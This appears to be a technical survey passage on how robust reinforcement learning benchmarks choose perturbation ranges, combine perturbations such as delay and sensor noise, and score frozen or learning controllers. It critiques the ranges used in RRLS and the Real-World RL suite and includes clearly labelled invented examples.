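Zouitine and colleagues took the mass and friction ranges in RRLS from work on M2TD3, a method that Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*. M2TD3 trains a controller for the worst conditions in a given range. It keeps several candidates for the worst physics settings, improves the controller against whichever candidate currently lowers its performance most, and adjusts that candidate to lower performance further. It replaces a candidate with a new uniform draw from the range when that candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. The range therefore determines both the training and the test conditions.

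Tanabe and colleagues assume that the real system matches some unknown setting inside the range, and that this setting stays fixed during an episode. Their examples are mass-produced robot arms that share a controller but differ slightly because of manufacturing errors, and an arm that ages too slowly to change noticeably within one episode. Under these assumptions, a controller that performs well in the worst case over the range will also perform well on the real machine.

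The ranges that RRLS derives from this work are hard to reconcile with those examples. The table below gives the widest set for each task. The last column shows the share of the range below the reference value. Roughly the same share of test values falls below it, since the default RRLS test spaces them evenly.

| Task | Quantity | Reference | Range | As multiples | Share below reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
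| Ant | Torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.30–9.1 | 8% |
| Ant | Front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.25–75 | 1% |
| Ant | Front right leg mass | 0.06 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.17–50 | 2% |
| HalfCheetah | Floor friction | 0.4 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.25–10 | 8% |
| HalfCheetah | Torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1–7.0 | 0.016–1.10 | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | Back thigh mass | 1.53 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.07–1.96 | 49% |
| Hopper | Floor friction | 1.00 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.1–3.0 | 31% |
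| Hopper | Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.03–0.85 | 100% |
| Hopper | Thigh mass | 3.93 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.03–1.02 | 98% |
| HumanoidStandup | Torso mass | 8.32 | 0.1–16.0 | 0.01–1.92 | 52% |
| HumanoidStandup | Right foot mass | 1.77 | 0.1–5.0 | 0.06–2.8 | 34% |
| HumanoidStandup | Left thigh mass | 4.53 | 0.1–8.0 | 0.02–1.77 | 56% |
| InvertedPendulum | Pole mass | 4.90 | 1.0–31.0 | 0.20–6.3 | 13% |
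| InvertedPendulum | Cart mass | 9.42 | 1.0–11.0 | 0.11–1.17 | 84% |
| Walker | Floor friction | 0.7 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.14–5.7 | 15% |
| Walker | Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1–5.0 | 0.03–1.42 | 70% |
| Walker | Thigh mass | 3.93 | 0.1–6.0 | 0.03–1.53 | 65% |

The hopper's reference torso mass is 3.53, but its range stops at 3.0. The reference is probably right and the upper limit too low, since Pinto and colleagues also give 3.53 as the standard mass. Every torso in the hopper's two- and three-quantity tests is therefore at least 15 per cent lighter than the one in the nominal task.

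Most of the ant's torso-mass range tests a heavier torso, up to nine times the reference, while most of the HalfCheetah's tests a lighter one. Averaging the two results into a single figure for robustness to torso mass would therefore mix different problems. About 85 per cent of the walker's friction range, and 92 per cent of the HalfCheetah's, has more grip than normal, whereas Pinto and colleagues' example of ice has less. At the upper limit of 4.0, the floor can resist sliding with up to four times the force pressing the foot down.

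The limits look like round numbers chosen for convenience. The lower limit is 0.1 both for a torso that normally weighs 0.33 and for one that normally weighs 8.32. In HumanoidStandup, the right foot can weigh up to 8.0 in the two-quantity version but only 5.0 in the three-quantity version, which Zouitine and colleagues intend to be harder. They defend the ranges by saying that earlier work used them and that they make the test thorough and challenging. These reasons support making the test difficult, but they don't establish whether any machine would vary this much.

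In RRLS, each component of an applied force ranges from −3 to 3, and Zouitine and colleagues cite Pinto and colleagues' RARL paper for these ranges. That paper describes where the forces act but gives no numerical limit, so the figure must come from somewhere else, perhaps the code. Two of the six RRLS tasks, Ant and HumanoidStandup, were not among the five tasks in the RARL paper, so RRLS must have extended the limit to them.

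If the units are newtons and kilograms, the force limit of 3 is about 93 per cent of the weight of the ant's torso but less than 4 per cent of the weight of the humanoid's. A controller could easily look more robust on the humanoid simply because the pushes are weaker relative to its weight.

Inherited ranges make new results easier to compare with old ones and prevent the author of a new method from choosing convenient limits, but they also preserve the earlier author's choices. M2TD3, which had the best average worst-case score in RRLS's published comparison, was tested on ranges from its own experiments. Domain randomization also trained on the full ranges, so this doesn't show that the result is wrong, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison on ranges that neither method's inventors chose.

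### Tuning the size to the method

When a learned adversary supplies the perturbation, the size is usually a cap on the force the adversary may apply. Pinto and colleagues explain that their method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when the cap is zero, and that raising the cap makes the controller train on worse episodes. The cap therefore plays a similar role to the fraction in conditional value at risk. They add that learning becomes unstable if the cap is very high, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the controller from doing its task. Useful caps lie between these extremes, and researchers usually find them by trial and error.

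*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant of RARL that steadies training by combining the value estimates of several networks. The experiments use four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and cap the adversary's force at 0.005 on the cart-pole and at 1.0 on the walker, hopper and cheetah. Wu and colleagues say they carefully tuned the strength for each task to be large enough to produce robustness, and capped it to keep the controller's learning from collapsing.

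This is a sensible way to choose a training setting, because each task needs its own value. As the RRLS forces show, the same force would be trivial on one robot and overwhelming on another. Using the tuned force in the test as well is a problem, because the largest force at which one algorithm still learns may be too strong for a second and too weak for a third. A comparison at that force favours whichever algorithm it suits. The risk seems moderate here, because Wu and colleagues say their environments follow the configuration of QARL, an earlier method they compare against. They also tested the controllers on changed masses and friction with no adversary present.

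Their cart-pole results show how sensitive such a comparison can be. After training, they froze each controller and trained a new adversary against it. UACER averaged a return of 335, while two of the four competing methods scored zero in all five runs. The task rewards only success, so a near miss and a complete failure both score zero. The test therefore can't show how close those two methods came to succeeding, or whether a slightly smaller force would have closed the gap. Repeating it with several caps on the force would answer both questions.

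### Ordinary and extreme ranges

A single range also mixes conditions that resemble training with conditions that don't. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tests the two separately, as interpolation (performance in environments similar to those seen in training) and extrapolation (performance outside the training distribution).

Suppose an agent trains with torso masses between 0.8 and 1.2 times the default. A test at 1.1 is interpolation, even if the agent never trained at exactly that mass, while a test at 1.5 is extrapolation. The agent could score very well at 1.1 and badly at 1.5, in which case the average of the two scores would not reflect its performance on either test.

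Whether a test condition is interpolation or extrapolation depends on what each agent trained on, which complicates comparisons within a suite. In RRLS, domain randomization and M2TD3 train across the same range that the test covers, so for them the test is interpolation. The standard algorithm TD3 trains only at the reference values, so for it nearly every test condition is extrapolation. When a robust method beats TD3 on this test, some of its advantage may come from having trained on such conditions. That may be what a user wants if the user knows the range in advance, but it is little evidence of how the method will perform on a machine outside the range.

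Two ranges also need two sets of limits, which Packer and colleagues' distinction doesn't determine. Someone still has to decide where ordinary conditions end and how far beyond them to test.

### Measuring a machine

Tanabe and colleagues assume that the real system lies inside the range, and the most direct way to satisfy that assumption is to measure real systems. A researcher can weigh a robot's parts, drag its foot across different floors with a force gauge, and record the time between a sensor reading and the motor's response. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention 2019 work by Ahn and others that paired simple robots with simulators tuned to be physically realistic. Chen and colleagues list models of motors and latency among the ways roboticists have narrowed the gap between simulation and hardware.

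Perturbation sizes are hard to base on measurements because most of the standard tasks, such as the two-dimensional hopper, have no physical counterpart. Designers could use percentages measured on a comparable machine, but mass might vary by quite different percentages on a small hopping robot and a large one. The humanoids and the two-armed robot in RobustRLlib are closer to machines that people build, so measurement is at least possible for those tasks.

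Sampling is a further difficulty. If an engineer weighs ten robots from one production line and takes the lightest and heaviest as limits, the chance that an eleventh robot falls outside them is

$$\frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%,$$

because the eleventh is as likely as any other to be the lightest or heaviest of the group. With 100 robots the chance falls to 2 per cent. A worst-case method needs the true limits of the range, which are what a small sample estimates least well. Some quantities also belong to more than the robot. Friction depends on the floor and on any dust or water there, so a measurement in the laboratory may be a poor guide to a warehouse.

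Measured ranges may also be too narrow to distinguish one method from another, the same problem that led to the unusually large changes in *Robust Predictable Control*. If manufacturing varies a torso's mass by 3 per cent, every competent controller may pass. That would be good news for an engineer who has to deploy the robot, even though it would not show which method is more robust.

### Whether a range needs a physical basis

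One could reasonably argue that physical realism does not matter for a benchmark, because the walker is only a crude model of a robot and the suite exists to compare algorithms. On this view, a shin eight times too long is a good test if some methods handle it better than others, and sweeping is the right way to choose sizes because it finds the settings that separate methods.

This argument is partly right. A range can't be used to rank methods if they all score near the maximum or all score near zero. If the claim is only that one algorithm tolerates larger changes than another, the range's limits need no physical justification.

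The ranking of two methods can depend on the limits chosen. In an invented example, controller A returns at least 900 for torso masses between 0.9 and 1.3 times the default, but only 50 at 0.03 times the default. Controller B returns 700 at every mass. A has the better worst-case return over the narrow range, but B has the better one over the RRLS walker range, which starts at 0.03. Both rankings are correct, but only A is useful to someone who needs a return of 800 and whose robots all fall within the narrow range.

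Worst-case scores are especially sensitive to this choice. If one range $\mathcal{P}_1$ lies inside a wider one $\mathcal{P}_2$, then for any controller $\pi$

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_2} J(\pi; P) \;\le\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_1} J(\pi; P),$$

since the wider range contains every condition in the narrower one and possibly a worse one. Widening a range can lower the worst-case return or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A designer can therefore make almost any controller look fragile by moving a limit far enough. Chen and colleagues report that both robust methods and standard ones deteriorate markedly as perturbations intensify, so a statement that a method is robust means little without the size of the perturbation.

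The claims made for these suites also go beyond ranking controllers. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues want to reproduce difficulties found in complex real systems, and Chen and colleagues present their results as guidance for designing methods that can cope with deployment. These claims need evidence that the tested sizes relate to deployment, which neither the ranges in RRLS nor the wider physical ranges in the Real-World RL suite provide.

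The two positions can be reconciled because a researcher can publish more than one range. Pinto and colleagues plotted return against torso mass, so readers can look at the part of the curve relevant to their robot. A suite could do the same and mark two ranges, a working range from measurements and a wider stress range from a sweep. This takes more simulation time, but running a trained controller takes little computation compared with training it.

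### Setting a range for torso mass

Suppose a company builds a physical version of the walker, with a design torso mass of 3.53 kilograms, and wants to choose a training method. All measurements and returns below are invented.

The engineers start with what can change the mass. They weigh ten torsos and find values from 3.48 to 3.59 kilograms. Customers can fit a battery that is 0.15 kilograms lighter than the standard one or another that is 0.30 heavier, and the robot may carry up to 0.40 kilograms of equipment. The extremes are

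$$3.48 - 0.15 = 3.33 \quad\text{and}\quad 3.59 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 4.29,$$

or 0.94 and 1.22 times the design mass. Ten torsos are a small sample, so the engineers round outwards to 0.90 and 1.25, which gives a working range of 3.18 to 4.41 kilograms. The RRLS range for the walker's torso, 0.1 to 5.0, contains all of this, but three quarters of the RRLS range lies outside it.

Next they check that the simulator makes the change they intend. Raising the mass value alone may leave the torso's rotational inertia unchanged. Equipment strapped to the top of the torso also raises its centre of mass, which makes the robot easier to tip over than if the torso were uniformly denser. So they model the equipment as a separate weight on top and scale the torso's rotational inertia with its mass. They also read the default mass from the loaded model instead of copying it from a paper, which guards against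 a mismatch like the one in the humanoid's damping.

The engineers then train a standard controller on the nominal task, freeze it, and run it with masses from a quarter of the default to four times the default. Each mass is about 1.41 times the previous one, so the test samples lighter and heavier torsos equally. The return is 900 at the default mass and stays above 850 between 0.71 and 1.41 times the default. It falls to 600 at 0.5, to 500 at 2.0 and to 100 at 2.83. The standard controller thus handles the whole working range, and the engineers may not need a robust method for torso mass.

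Designers who still want to compare methods need a stress range, and they should check that a controller can perform well at its extremes. To do this, they train a separate specialist controller at each extreme, with the torso mass fixed throughout training. The specialists earn returns of 880 at half the default mass and 850 at twice the default, so a good controller exists for both bodies. At 2.83 times the default, the specialist earns only 120. Perhaps the motors are too weak for such a heavy torso, or perhaps the training failed, but either way a low score at that mass would be weak evidence about robustness. They therefore set the stress range at 0.5 to 2.0 times the default mass.

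The engineers fix both ranges before they train any of the competing methods, so that nobody can move a limit after seeing who wins. Methods that train on varied masses may use only the working range, which makes the rest of the stress range extrapolation for every method. The published entry would then look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.53 kg, read from the loaded model |
| Working range | 0.90–1.25 times the default, from ten weighed torsos, battery options and maximum equipment load |
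| Stress range | 0.5–2.0 times the default, from a sweep of a frozen standard controller |
| Feasibility check | Specialist controllers returned 880 and 850 at the stress limits |
| Training | Masses from the working range only |
| Also changes with mass | Rotational inertia; equipment modelled as a separate weight on top |
| Results | Return at every tested mass, with both ranges marked |

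## What happens when several perturbations are combined

Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold point out that physical systems rarely have only one imperfection at a time. A controller that tolerates noise, delay and wear separately may still fail when they occur together, so some suites include compound perturbations, which apply two or more kinds of perturbation at once.

Chen and colleagues report that the Real-World RL suite, Robust-Gymnasium and their own RobustRLlib test combinations of perturbations. They say RRLS does so only partially, presumably because the quantities it varies together, such as torso mass and floor friction, are all physics parameters.

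### The Easy, Medium and Hard tests

The Real-World RL suite has a combined test at three difficulty levels for each of four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. According to Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020), users load a test with a single argument, such as `combined_challenge='easy'`.

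The Easy level combines nine perturbations at the sizes already listed: late actions, late observations, late rewards, noisy actions, noisy observations, dropped readings, stuck readings, dummy observations and changes to one physical quantity. The Medium and Hard levels increase all nine and add action repetition. The tests leave out the safety constraints and the mixed reward.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG and DMPO with all the perturbations active together, using 30,000 episodes and five runs per setting, as in their sweeps. D4PG adjusts a deterministic controller in the direction that raises its estimated return. DMPO samples several actions, gives the better ones more weight, and fits a controller with some randomness to the result. The table gives the mean return over the last 100 training episodes, out of a possible 1,000, with the standard deviation in brackets.

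| Algorithm and level | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, nominal | 860 (6) | 983 (10) | 999 (0.3) | 934 (27) |
| D4PG, Easy | 482 (85) | 514 (70) | 788 (87) | 103 (22) |
| D4PG, Medium | 175 (52) | 75 (17) | 268 (136) | 1.3 (1.0) |
| D4PG, Hard | 108 (58) | 60 (18) | 281 (123) | 1.3 (0.8) |
| DMPO, nominal | 859 (18) | 978 (15) | 998 (4) | 788 (34) |
| DMPO, Easy | 464 (89) | 474 (75) | 568 (211) | 1.3 (1.1) |
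| DMPO, Medium | 156 (36) | 65 (17) | 180 (92) | 1.3 (0.9) |
| DMPO, Hard | 138 (56) | 63 (19) | 145 (93) | 1.4 (0.8) |

The Easy results are the surprising ones, because each perturbation did little harm by itself at this level. Together, the perturbations roughly halved the return on the cart-pole and the walker. The quadruped did better, and the humanoid barely walked.

Medium and Hard are difficult to tell apart. The gap between them is larger than both standard deviations only for D4PG on the cart-pole, and in two of the eight comparisons the mean return is slightly higher at Hard. Most of these scores are probably at a floor, where the robot falls early whatever the exact settings. The suite includes a random controller as a code example, but the published results don't give its score, so it is unclear how much skill a return of 60 on the walker represents. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues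 write that they chose the levels after careful analysis of the combined effects, but that is hard to reconcile with two levels that give nearly the same results.

Scores near the floor also hide differences between algorithms. D4PG clearly beats DMPO on the humanoid at Easy, and probably on the quadruped. Both score about 1 on the humanoid at Medium and Hard, and a new method could be considerably better than either without scoring much higher.

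Some of the low scores may come from agents that needed more training. Training stopped after 30,000 episodes, and wider physical ranges had already slowed learning when Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested them separately. Even without perturbations, DMPO had not matched D4PG on the humanoid by that point. The low scores therefore don't establish that the tasks are impossible or that these two algorithms could never learn them.

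### Why mild perturbations compound

To correct an error, a controller needs to know roughly what state the robot will be in when its command takes effect. Delay, noise and missing readings each remove some of that information, and the usual remedy for one often depends on information that another has removed. Averaging several readings reduces noise, but under a delay those readings are already old. Neighbouring readings can help fill in a missing one, though less well if they are noisy. Predicting the robot's motion can make up for a delay, but the prediction will be wrong if its thigh length has changed.

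A rough calculation can use the simplified pole from the earlier cart-pole example, whose lean grows by 20 per cent per step when left alone and changes by $0.5a$ after a push of size $a$. At the Easy setting, a reading reaches the controller three steps late, and the command based on it reaches the motor three steps after that. The controller must therefore choose each push to suit the lean six steps after its latest reading was taken.

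Suppose the controller knows the physics exactly and remembers its own commands. With delay alone, it can calculate the lean six steps ahead without error. With observation noise alone, its error has the same standard deviation as the noise, 0.1. With both, the error in the reading grows along with the predicted lean:

$$0.1 \times 1.2^6 \approx 0.30.$$

Action noise adds to this. Each noisy command shifts the lean by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and six such shifts happen between the reading and the moment the command takes effect. The total error is then

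$$\sqrt{(0.1 \times 1.2^6)^2 + \sum_{j=0}^{5} (0.05 \times 1.2^j)^2} \approx 0.37.$$

So a delay that was harmless by itself has more than tripled the effect of the noise. With Hard's 18 steps of total delay and the observation noise still at 0.1, the first term alone would be about 2.7 radians, or more than 150 degrees, and the prediction would be useless. A controller that combined many readings could do somewhat better.

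D4PG and DMPO were at a disadvantage compared with the controller in this calculation. Their published settings list ordinary network layers and mention no memory. Without a record of its recent commands, a controller can't tell which ones are still on their way to the motor, so it may issue the same correction several times. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work: adding recent history to the observation and using recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. They describe their own baselines as naive learners not designed for these difficulties. The scores are therefore good evidence about standard algorithms but much weaker evidence about methods with memory.

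It is also possible to explain some of the results without any special interaction. If each of the nine perturbations cost the walker 7 per cent of its return and the losses multiplied, the walker would keep

$$0.93^9 \approx 0.52$$

of its nominal return, which is the share D4PG kept at Easy. A loss of 7 per cent is arguably still close to the best return. On the humanoid, D4PG kept only 11 per cent, which would require a loss of about 22 per cent from each perturbation. That looks more like interaction, but the humanoid was also unusually sensitive to some perturbations by themselves, and its Easy range for joint damping may start at six times the default. The published scores are compatible with strong interactions but do not measure them.

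### More sensors, more missing readings

A robot with more sensors has more chances for one of them to fail. Readings drop out independently in this suite, so if a robot has $n$ readings and each is missing for a fraction $f$ of the time, the chance that at least one is missing at a given step is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

At Easy, the probability $f$ that a given reading is missing is 0.01. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list 18 readings for the walker, so at least one is missing in $1 - 0.99^{18}$, or about 17 per cent, of steps. For the humanoid's 67 readings, the figure is 49 per cent. The table also uses $f$ values of about 0.21 at Medium and 0.53 at Hard.

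| Robot | Readings | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | 5% | 69% | 98% |
| Walker | 18 | 17% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Humanoid | 67 | 49% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Quadruped | 78 | 54% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures count only dropped readings. At Easy, stuck readings are just as likely as dropped ones. If the two occur independently, the share of steps with at least one fault rises to 30 per cent for the walker and 74 per cent for the humanoid. At Hard, the walker is missing nine or ten of its 18 readings at a typical step.

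This helps explain how faults can be frequent at a rate of only 1 per cent, but the number of faults predicts the damage poorly. The quadruped has the most readings and the most frequent faults, yet it kept the largest share of its return at Easy under both algorithms. The stability that helped it in the action-repetition sweep probably helped here too. Some of its readings may also overlap, so losing one would matter little. For the humanoid, one wrong balance reading could do much more damage than several other wrong readings.

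### Learning from logs of a perturbed system

Many operators can't let an untrained agent experiment on their machines, but they have logs from an existing controller. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on such logs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried this under the Easy combination as well.

To make the logs, they trained three DMPO agents and saved each at about 75 per cent of its final performance. They then trained two offline learners on episodes recorded from these controllers. One was a version of D4PG that learns only from the logs. The other was CRR, which imitates a logged action when it estimates that the action was better than the controller's usual choice.

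CRR learned something useful only on the quadruped, and even there it performed below the best possible level. It did not reach a reasonable level on the cart-pole or the walker, and D4PG failed everywhere. For the humanoid there was nothing worth learning from, because DMPO itself had scored about 1.

The cart-pole result is weak evidence about the effect of compound perturbations, because offline learning also failed on the unperturbed cart-pole. The walker result is more informative, because offline learning did decently on the walker's unperturbed logs. But the perturbations made the walker's task harder and also worsened its logs. Three quarters of DMPO's return on the walker is about 730 without perturbations and about 360 at Easy, so the offline agent had much poorer behaviour to imitate. The amount of data doesn't explain the quadruped's success, because its logs contained 500 episodes,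 compared with 5,000 for the walker.

Other researchers can repeat the experiment. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 40 offline datasets on eight tasks, some recorded without perturbations and some under the Easy combination.

### Combinations taken from robot work

Chen and colleagues based their compound tests on published robotics work. For the one-legged hopper, they adapted changes to the physics, motors, outside forces and delays from OmniH2O, a 2024 system for operating a humanoid robot remotely. For Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, they adapted changes to the physics, observations and control rate from 2018 work by Peng and others on moving controllers from simulation to physical robots. They also moved the goal and labelled that change separately.

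Roboticists had a practical reason to consider these factors together, so the combinations are easier to defend than a list of everything a suite can do. The perturbation sizes have weaker support, because a delay or force that suits a humanoid may not suit a one-legged hopper with a different body and control rate.

Chen and colleagues tested the two robust methods they judged strongest. ATLA-SA-PPO, which has a recurrent memory, learns by interacting with the task while an adversary alters its observations. RORL learns from fixed data and discourages large changes in its decisions when an observation changes slightly. They froze both before the test, whereas the agents in the Real-World RL experiments could adapt to the combined perturbations as they trained.

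Changes to the physics lowered scores the most on both tasks. On the hopper, delay had the next largest effect, reducing the score by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues explain that a late action makes a balancing robot fall, whereas it might only slow down another kind of movement. On Pusher, moving the goal had the second largest effect, reducing the score by about a quarter. Combining all the perturbations lowered scores more than any one of them alone, and both methods fell below half of their nominal scores.

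For the hopper, that last result adds little to what the individual tests showed. Delay alone left about a third of the score and the physics changes left less, so the combined score would have fallen below half even if the factors had not interacted. These tests combine perturbations that are already severe. The Easy results are better evidence that small problems can add up to a large one, because each perturbation in the Easy test is mild by itself.

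The ranking of factors also depends on how Chen and colleagues group them. On the hopper, physics changes cover both altered body properties and outside forces, while delay is a single kind of disturbance. A wider range of masses or a shorter delay could change the gap between the two, and perhaps their order on another task.

### Finding the cause of a failure

*Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the suite's paper, says the combined tests are meant to identify learners that would be good candidates for many real systems. An engineer can tell from a low score that a controller isn't ready, but not what to fix. The walker's return of 514 at Easy could be due mainly to delay, mainly to missing readings, or to the two together.

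One way to investigate is to test each perturbation alone. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues show such results for D4PG on a radar plot, which has one spoke per perturbation and marks the return along each spoke. One outline shows the best performance and three others show performance at each level of difficulty, so a dent in an outline marks a weakness. At the hardest level, D4PG did badly under every perturbation except extra dummy observations. It was less sensitive to delayed rewards and noisy actions, except on the humanoid.

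Since every point on the plot comes from a test of one perturbation, two perturbations that are harmful only together would leave no dent. Removing one perturbation at a time from the full combination can reveal them. In this invented example, the controller faces up to three perturbations:

| Active perturbations | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 950 |
| Delay | 900 |
| Noise | 880 |
| Missing readings | 920 |
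| Delay and noise | 400 |
| Delay and missing readings | 850 |
| Noise and missing readings | 840 |
| All three | 350 |

Delay, noise and missing readings lower the return by 50, 70 and 30 when applied separately, and none looks serious. When all three are present, removing the delay raises the return by 490 and removing the noise raises it by 500, but restoring the missing readings raises it by only 50. Most of the loss comes from combining delay and noise. The controller returns 400 under both, compared with 830 if their separate losses added up. An engineer could fix most of the problem by reducing either one.

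Here the gains from removing each perturbation separately add up to 1,040, although the three perturbations together reduce performance by only 600. When two perturbations do extra harm in combination, removing either one eliminates that extra harm, so the sum counts it twice. The gains therefore can't be read as each perturbation's share of the total loss.

Removing one perturbation at a time can also miss a cause. If a long delay and a high rate of missing readings would each topple the robot, it still falls when either is removed, so both appear harmless. The humanoid at Medium may be an example, since its return is already about 1 and might stay there after any single removal. Testing each perturbation alone would detect both causes, so the two procedures work best together. A radar plot could show both sets of results, using one outline for the perturbations tested alone and another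 for the full combination with each one removed in turn.

Comparing combinations of perturbations takes much more computation if the agent has to be retrained for each one. With four tasks and five runs per task, removing each of the nine perturbations at the Easy level in turn would take 180 new training runs per algorithm, and testing every subset would take 10,240. If the controller is frozen, the same comparisons need only test episodes. Testing all 32 subsets of five perturbations, with five trained controllers and 20 episodes per condition as in RobustRLlib, would take 3,200 episodes, about a tenth of one training run in the Real-World RL experiments. RobustRLlib also gives each perturbation its own random stream, so removing one doesn't change the random draws for the others.

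Retraining an agent and testing a frozen one can give different results for the same perturbation. An agent retrained without a delay can learn a different way of walking. A frozen controller that learned to push early to compensate for the delay will still push early once the delay is removed, and may do worse.

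## How test conditions are selected and scored

The meaning of a score on a perturbation suite depends on whether the controller is still learning during the test. RRLS and most of RobustRLlib's tests use frozen controllers, while the Real-World RL suite's combined tests score agents as they learn under the perturbations.

### Frozen controllers and learning agents

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues score the agent during learning on principle. Real systems, they argue, rarely come with a separate copy for practice, so the returns that an agent earns while it learns are the ones its owner has to live with. For the same reason they measure how costly the learning is. Their regret score is

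$$\frac{1}{R^*}\Big[K R^* - \sum_{i=0}^{K} R_i\Big],$$

where $R^*$ is the final mean return of the best algorithm on the task, $R_i$ is the agent's return in episode $i$, and $K$ is the episode at which the agent settles near $R^*$. If $R^*$ is 900 and an agent averages 450 over the 1,000 episodes before it settles, its regret is about 500, the equivalent of 500 good episodes lost. They also report instability, the percentage of later episodes that fall below the confidence interval around $R^*$. The printed formula for instability has the inequality the wrong way round and would count the good episodes, so anyone who reimplements it should follow the verbal definition.

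A frozen-policy test can't produce either number, because the controller no longer learns. It measures whether a finished controller still works under a change it wasn't retrained for. A manufacturer faces this situation when it ships one controller in a thousand slightly different robots. Because only the condition changes, a drop in return is easy to attribute to that change.

An agent trained for 30,000 episodes with a nine-step delay has had a long time to adapt to it, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a delay that first appears after training, which is what the manufacturer needs to know. Freezing the policy before introducing the delay tests this, but it can't show whether the agent would have recovered after a few more episodes of learning, which matters if the machine can keep learning in service.

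Robust-Gymnasium can apply perturbations during training or only at test time. Gu and colleagues compared the two on HalfCheetah, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to observations or actions. Standard algorithms lost more performance when the noise first appeared at test time. PCRPO, a method for tasks with safety constraints, did better when it trained with disturbances than without them. The gap between a nominal score and a score from training under perturbation therefore doesn't measure only the harm from the perturbation, because the perturbation may also have changed how well the agent learned.

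A frozen-policy test needs a rule for choosing which controller to freeze. Chen and colleagues use the final controller from each training run, except for RFQI, which learns from fixed data. For RFQI, they follow its inventors' procedure and use the best controller from the run, which gives it an advantage over the other methods.

### When the training range overlaps the test range

In RRLS, domain randomization and M2TD3 train on the same range used for testing. This is fair under the robust objective because that objective is defined over a given set of possible physics.

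RobustRLlib mostly separates the two ranges on its walking and running tasks. DR-SAC, which adds domain randomization to the standard algorithm SAC, trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength each between 0.9 and 1.1 times the default. The test uses eight values of each quantity, in four levels:

| Level | Test values, as multiples of the default | Relation to DR-SAC's training range |
|---|---|---|
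| Q1 | 0.9, 1.1 | At its limits |
| Q2 | 0.8, 1.2 | Outside |
| Q3 | 0.7, 1.3 | Outside |
| Q4 | 0.6, 1.4 | Outside |

Six of the eight values did not appear in DR-SAC's training, but that training did vary the same three quantities that the test changes. A method trained against altered observations had no such preparation. A stricter test would add a quantity that no method had varied in training, such as joint damping.

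The suite tests the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, under 31 conditions. Two are nominal, six lie inside the reference training ranges, eighteen are at the limits of those ranges, and five are beyond them. For example, floor friction varies between 0.2 and 1.1 in training but drops to 0.1 in the test. The performance score uses only the five conditions beyond the ranges. However, three of the five competing methods trained inside these ranges and the other two trained on the nominal robot, so the same test condition is farther from the training conditions for some methods than for others.

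### Grids and random draws

RRLS selects its test conditions with `generate_evaluation_set`. This function takes a perturbation range, picks evenly spaced values for each quantity in it, and returns one environment for every combination of those values. The `nb_mesh_dim` setting controls how many values each quantity gets. Zouitine and colleagues provide a default grid for each range so different research groups can test on identical conditions.

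Suppose the grid has 10 values for each of three quantities, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass. With five episodes per condition, as in the published experiments, one trained controller needs

$$10^3 \times 5 = 5{,}000 \text{ episodes}.$$

An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the test's 5,000 episodes could take 5 million simulated steps, as many as RRLS allows for training. Testing is still faster than training because it doesn't update any networks. Testing five methods on five tasks, with ten training runs for each method on each task, would take 1.25 million episodes. Each added quantity also multiplies the number of conditions. The ant's force perturbations in RRLS have six components, so a grid with 10 values of each would contain a million conditions.

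RobustRLlib's main test changes one quantity at a time. For the hopper, it tests three quantities at eight values each, which makes 24 conditions and, at 20 episodes per condition, 480 episodes. Testing every combination of these values and the defaults would take 729 conditions and 14,580 episodes. The one-at-a-time design can't detect a controller that tolerates weak motors and strong gravity separately but falls when they occur together. Chen and colleagues leave such cases to their compound tests, which cover only two tasks.

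The four levels also rank conditions by distance from the default, which isn't the same as difficulty. For a robot arm that reaches towards a target, Q1 to Q4 multiply the motor strength by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2. Q4 ranks as furthest from the default, but I expect many controllers would find Q3 harder, because it leaves the arm with a tenth of its normal strength while Q4 doubles it.

Random draws are the usual alternative to a grid. Their cost doesn't depend on the number of quantities, so they suit tests that change many things at once. RobustRLlib's compound test on the hopper draws new values for mass, friction, motor strength and delay in every episode. The mean return over such episodes estimates the average over the whole range, but a small number of draws is a poor way to look for the worst case. If a controller fails in 1 per cent of the range, the chance that 20 draws include at least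 one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

It takes about 300 draws to raise this chance to 95 per cent.

Whichever method a researcher uses, every controller should face the same conditions. Chen and colleagues use the same evaluation seed for every controller. If one of the 20 episodes has an awkward starting position, all the controllers get it, so it has less effect on the difference between them.

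### Adversaries

An adversary searches for conditions that hurt a particular controller. Robust-Gymnasium lets any algorithm serve as the adversary, and Gu and colleagues tried a large language model. The model receives a task description, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the controller to act on. They tested it on PPO, a standard algorithm, controlling the four-legged ant. They limited the model's noise to between 0.2 and 0.8 and compared it with uniform random noise in the same range. PPO lost more return under the language model's noise than under random noise, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500 steps.

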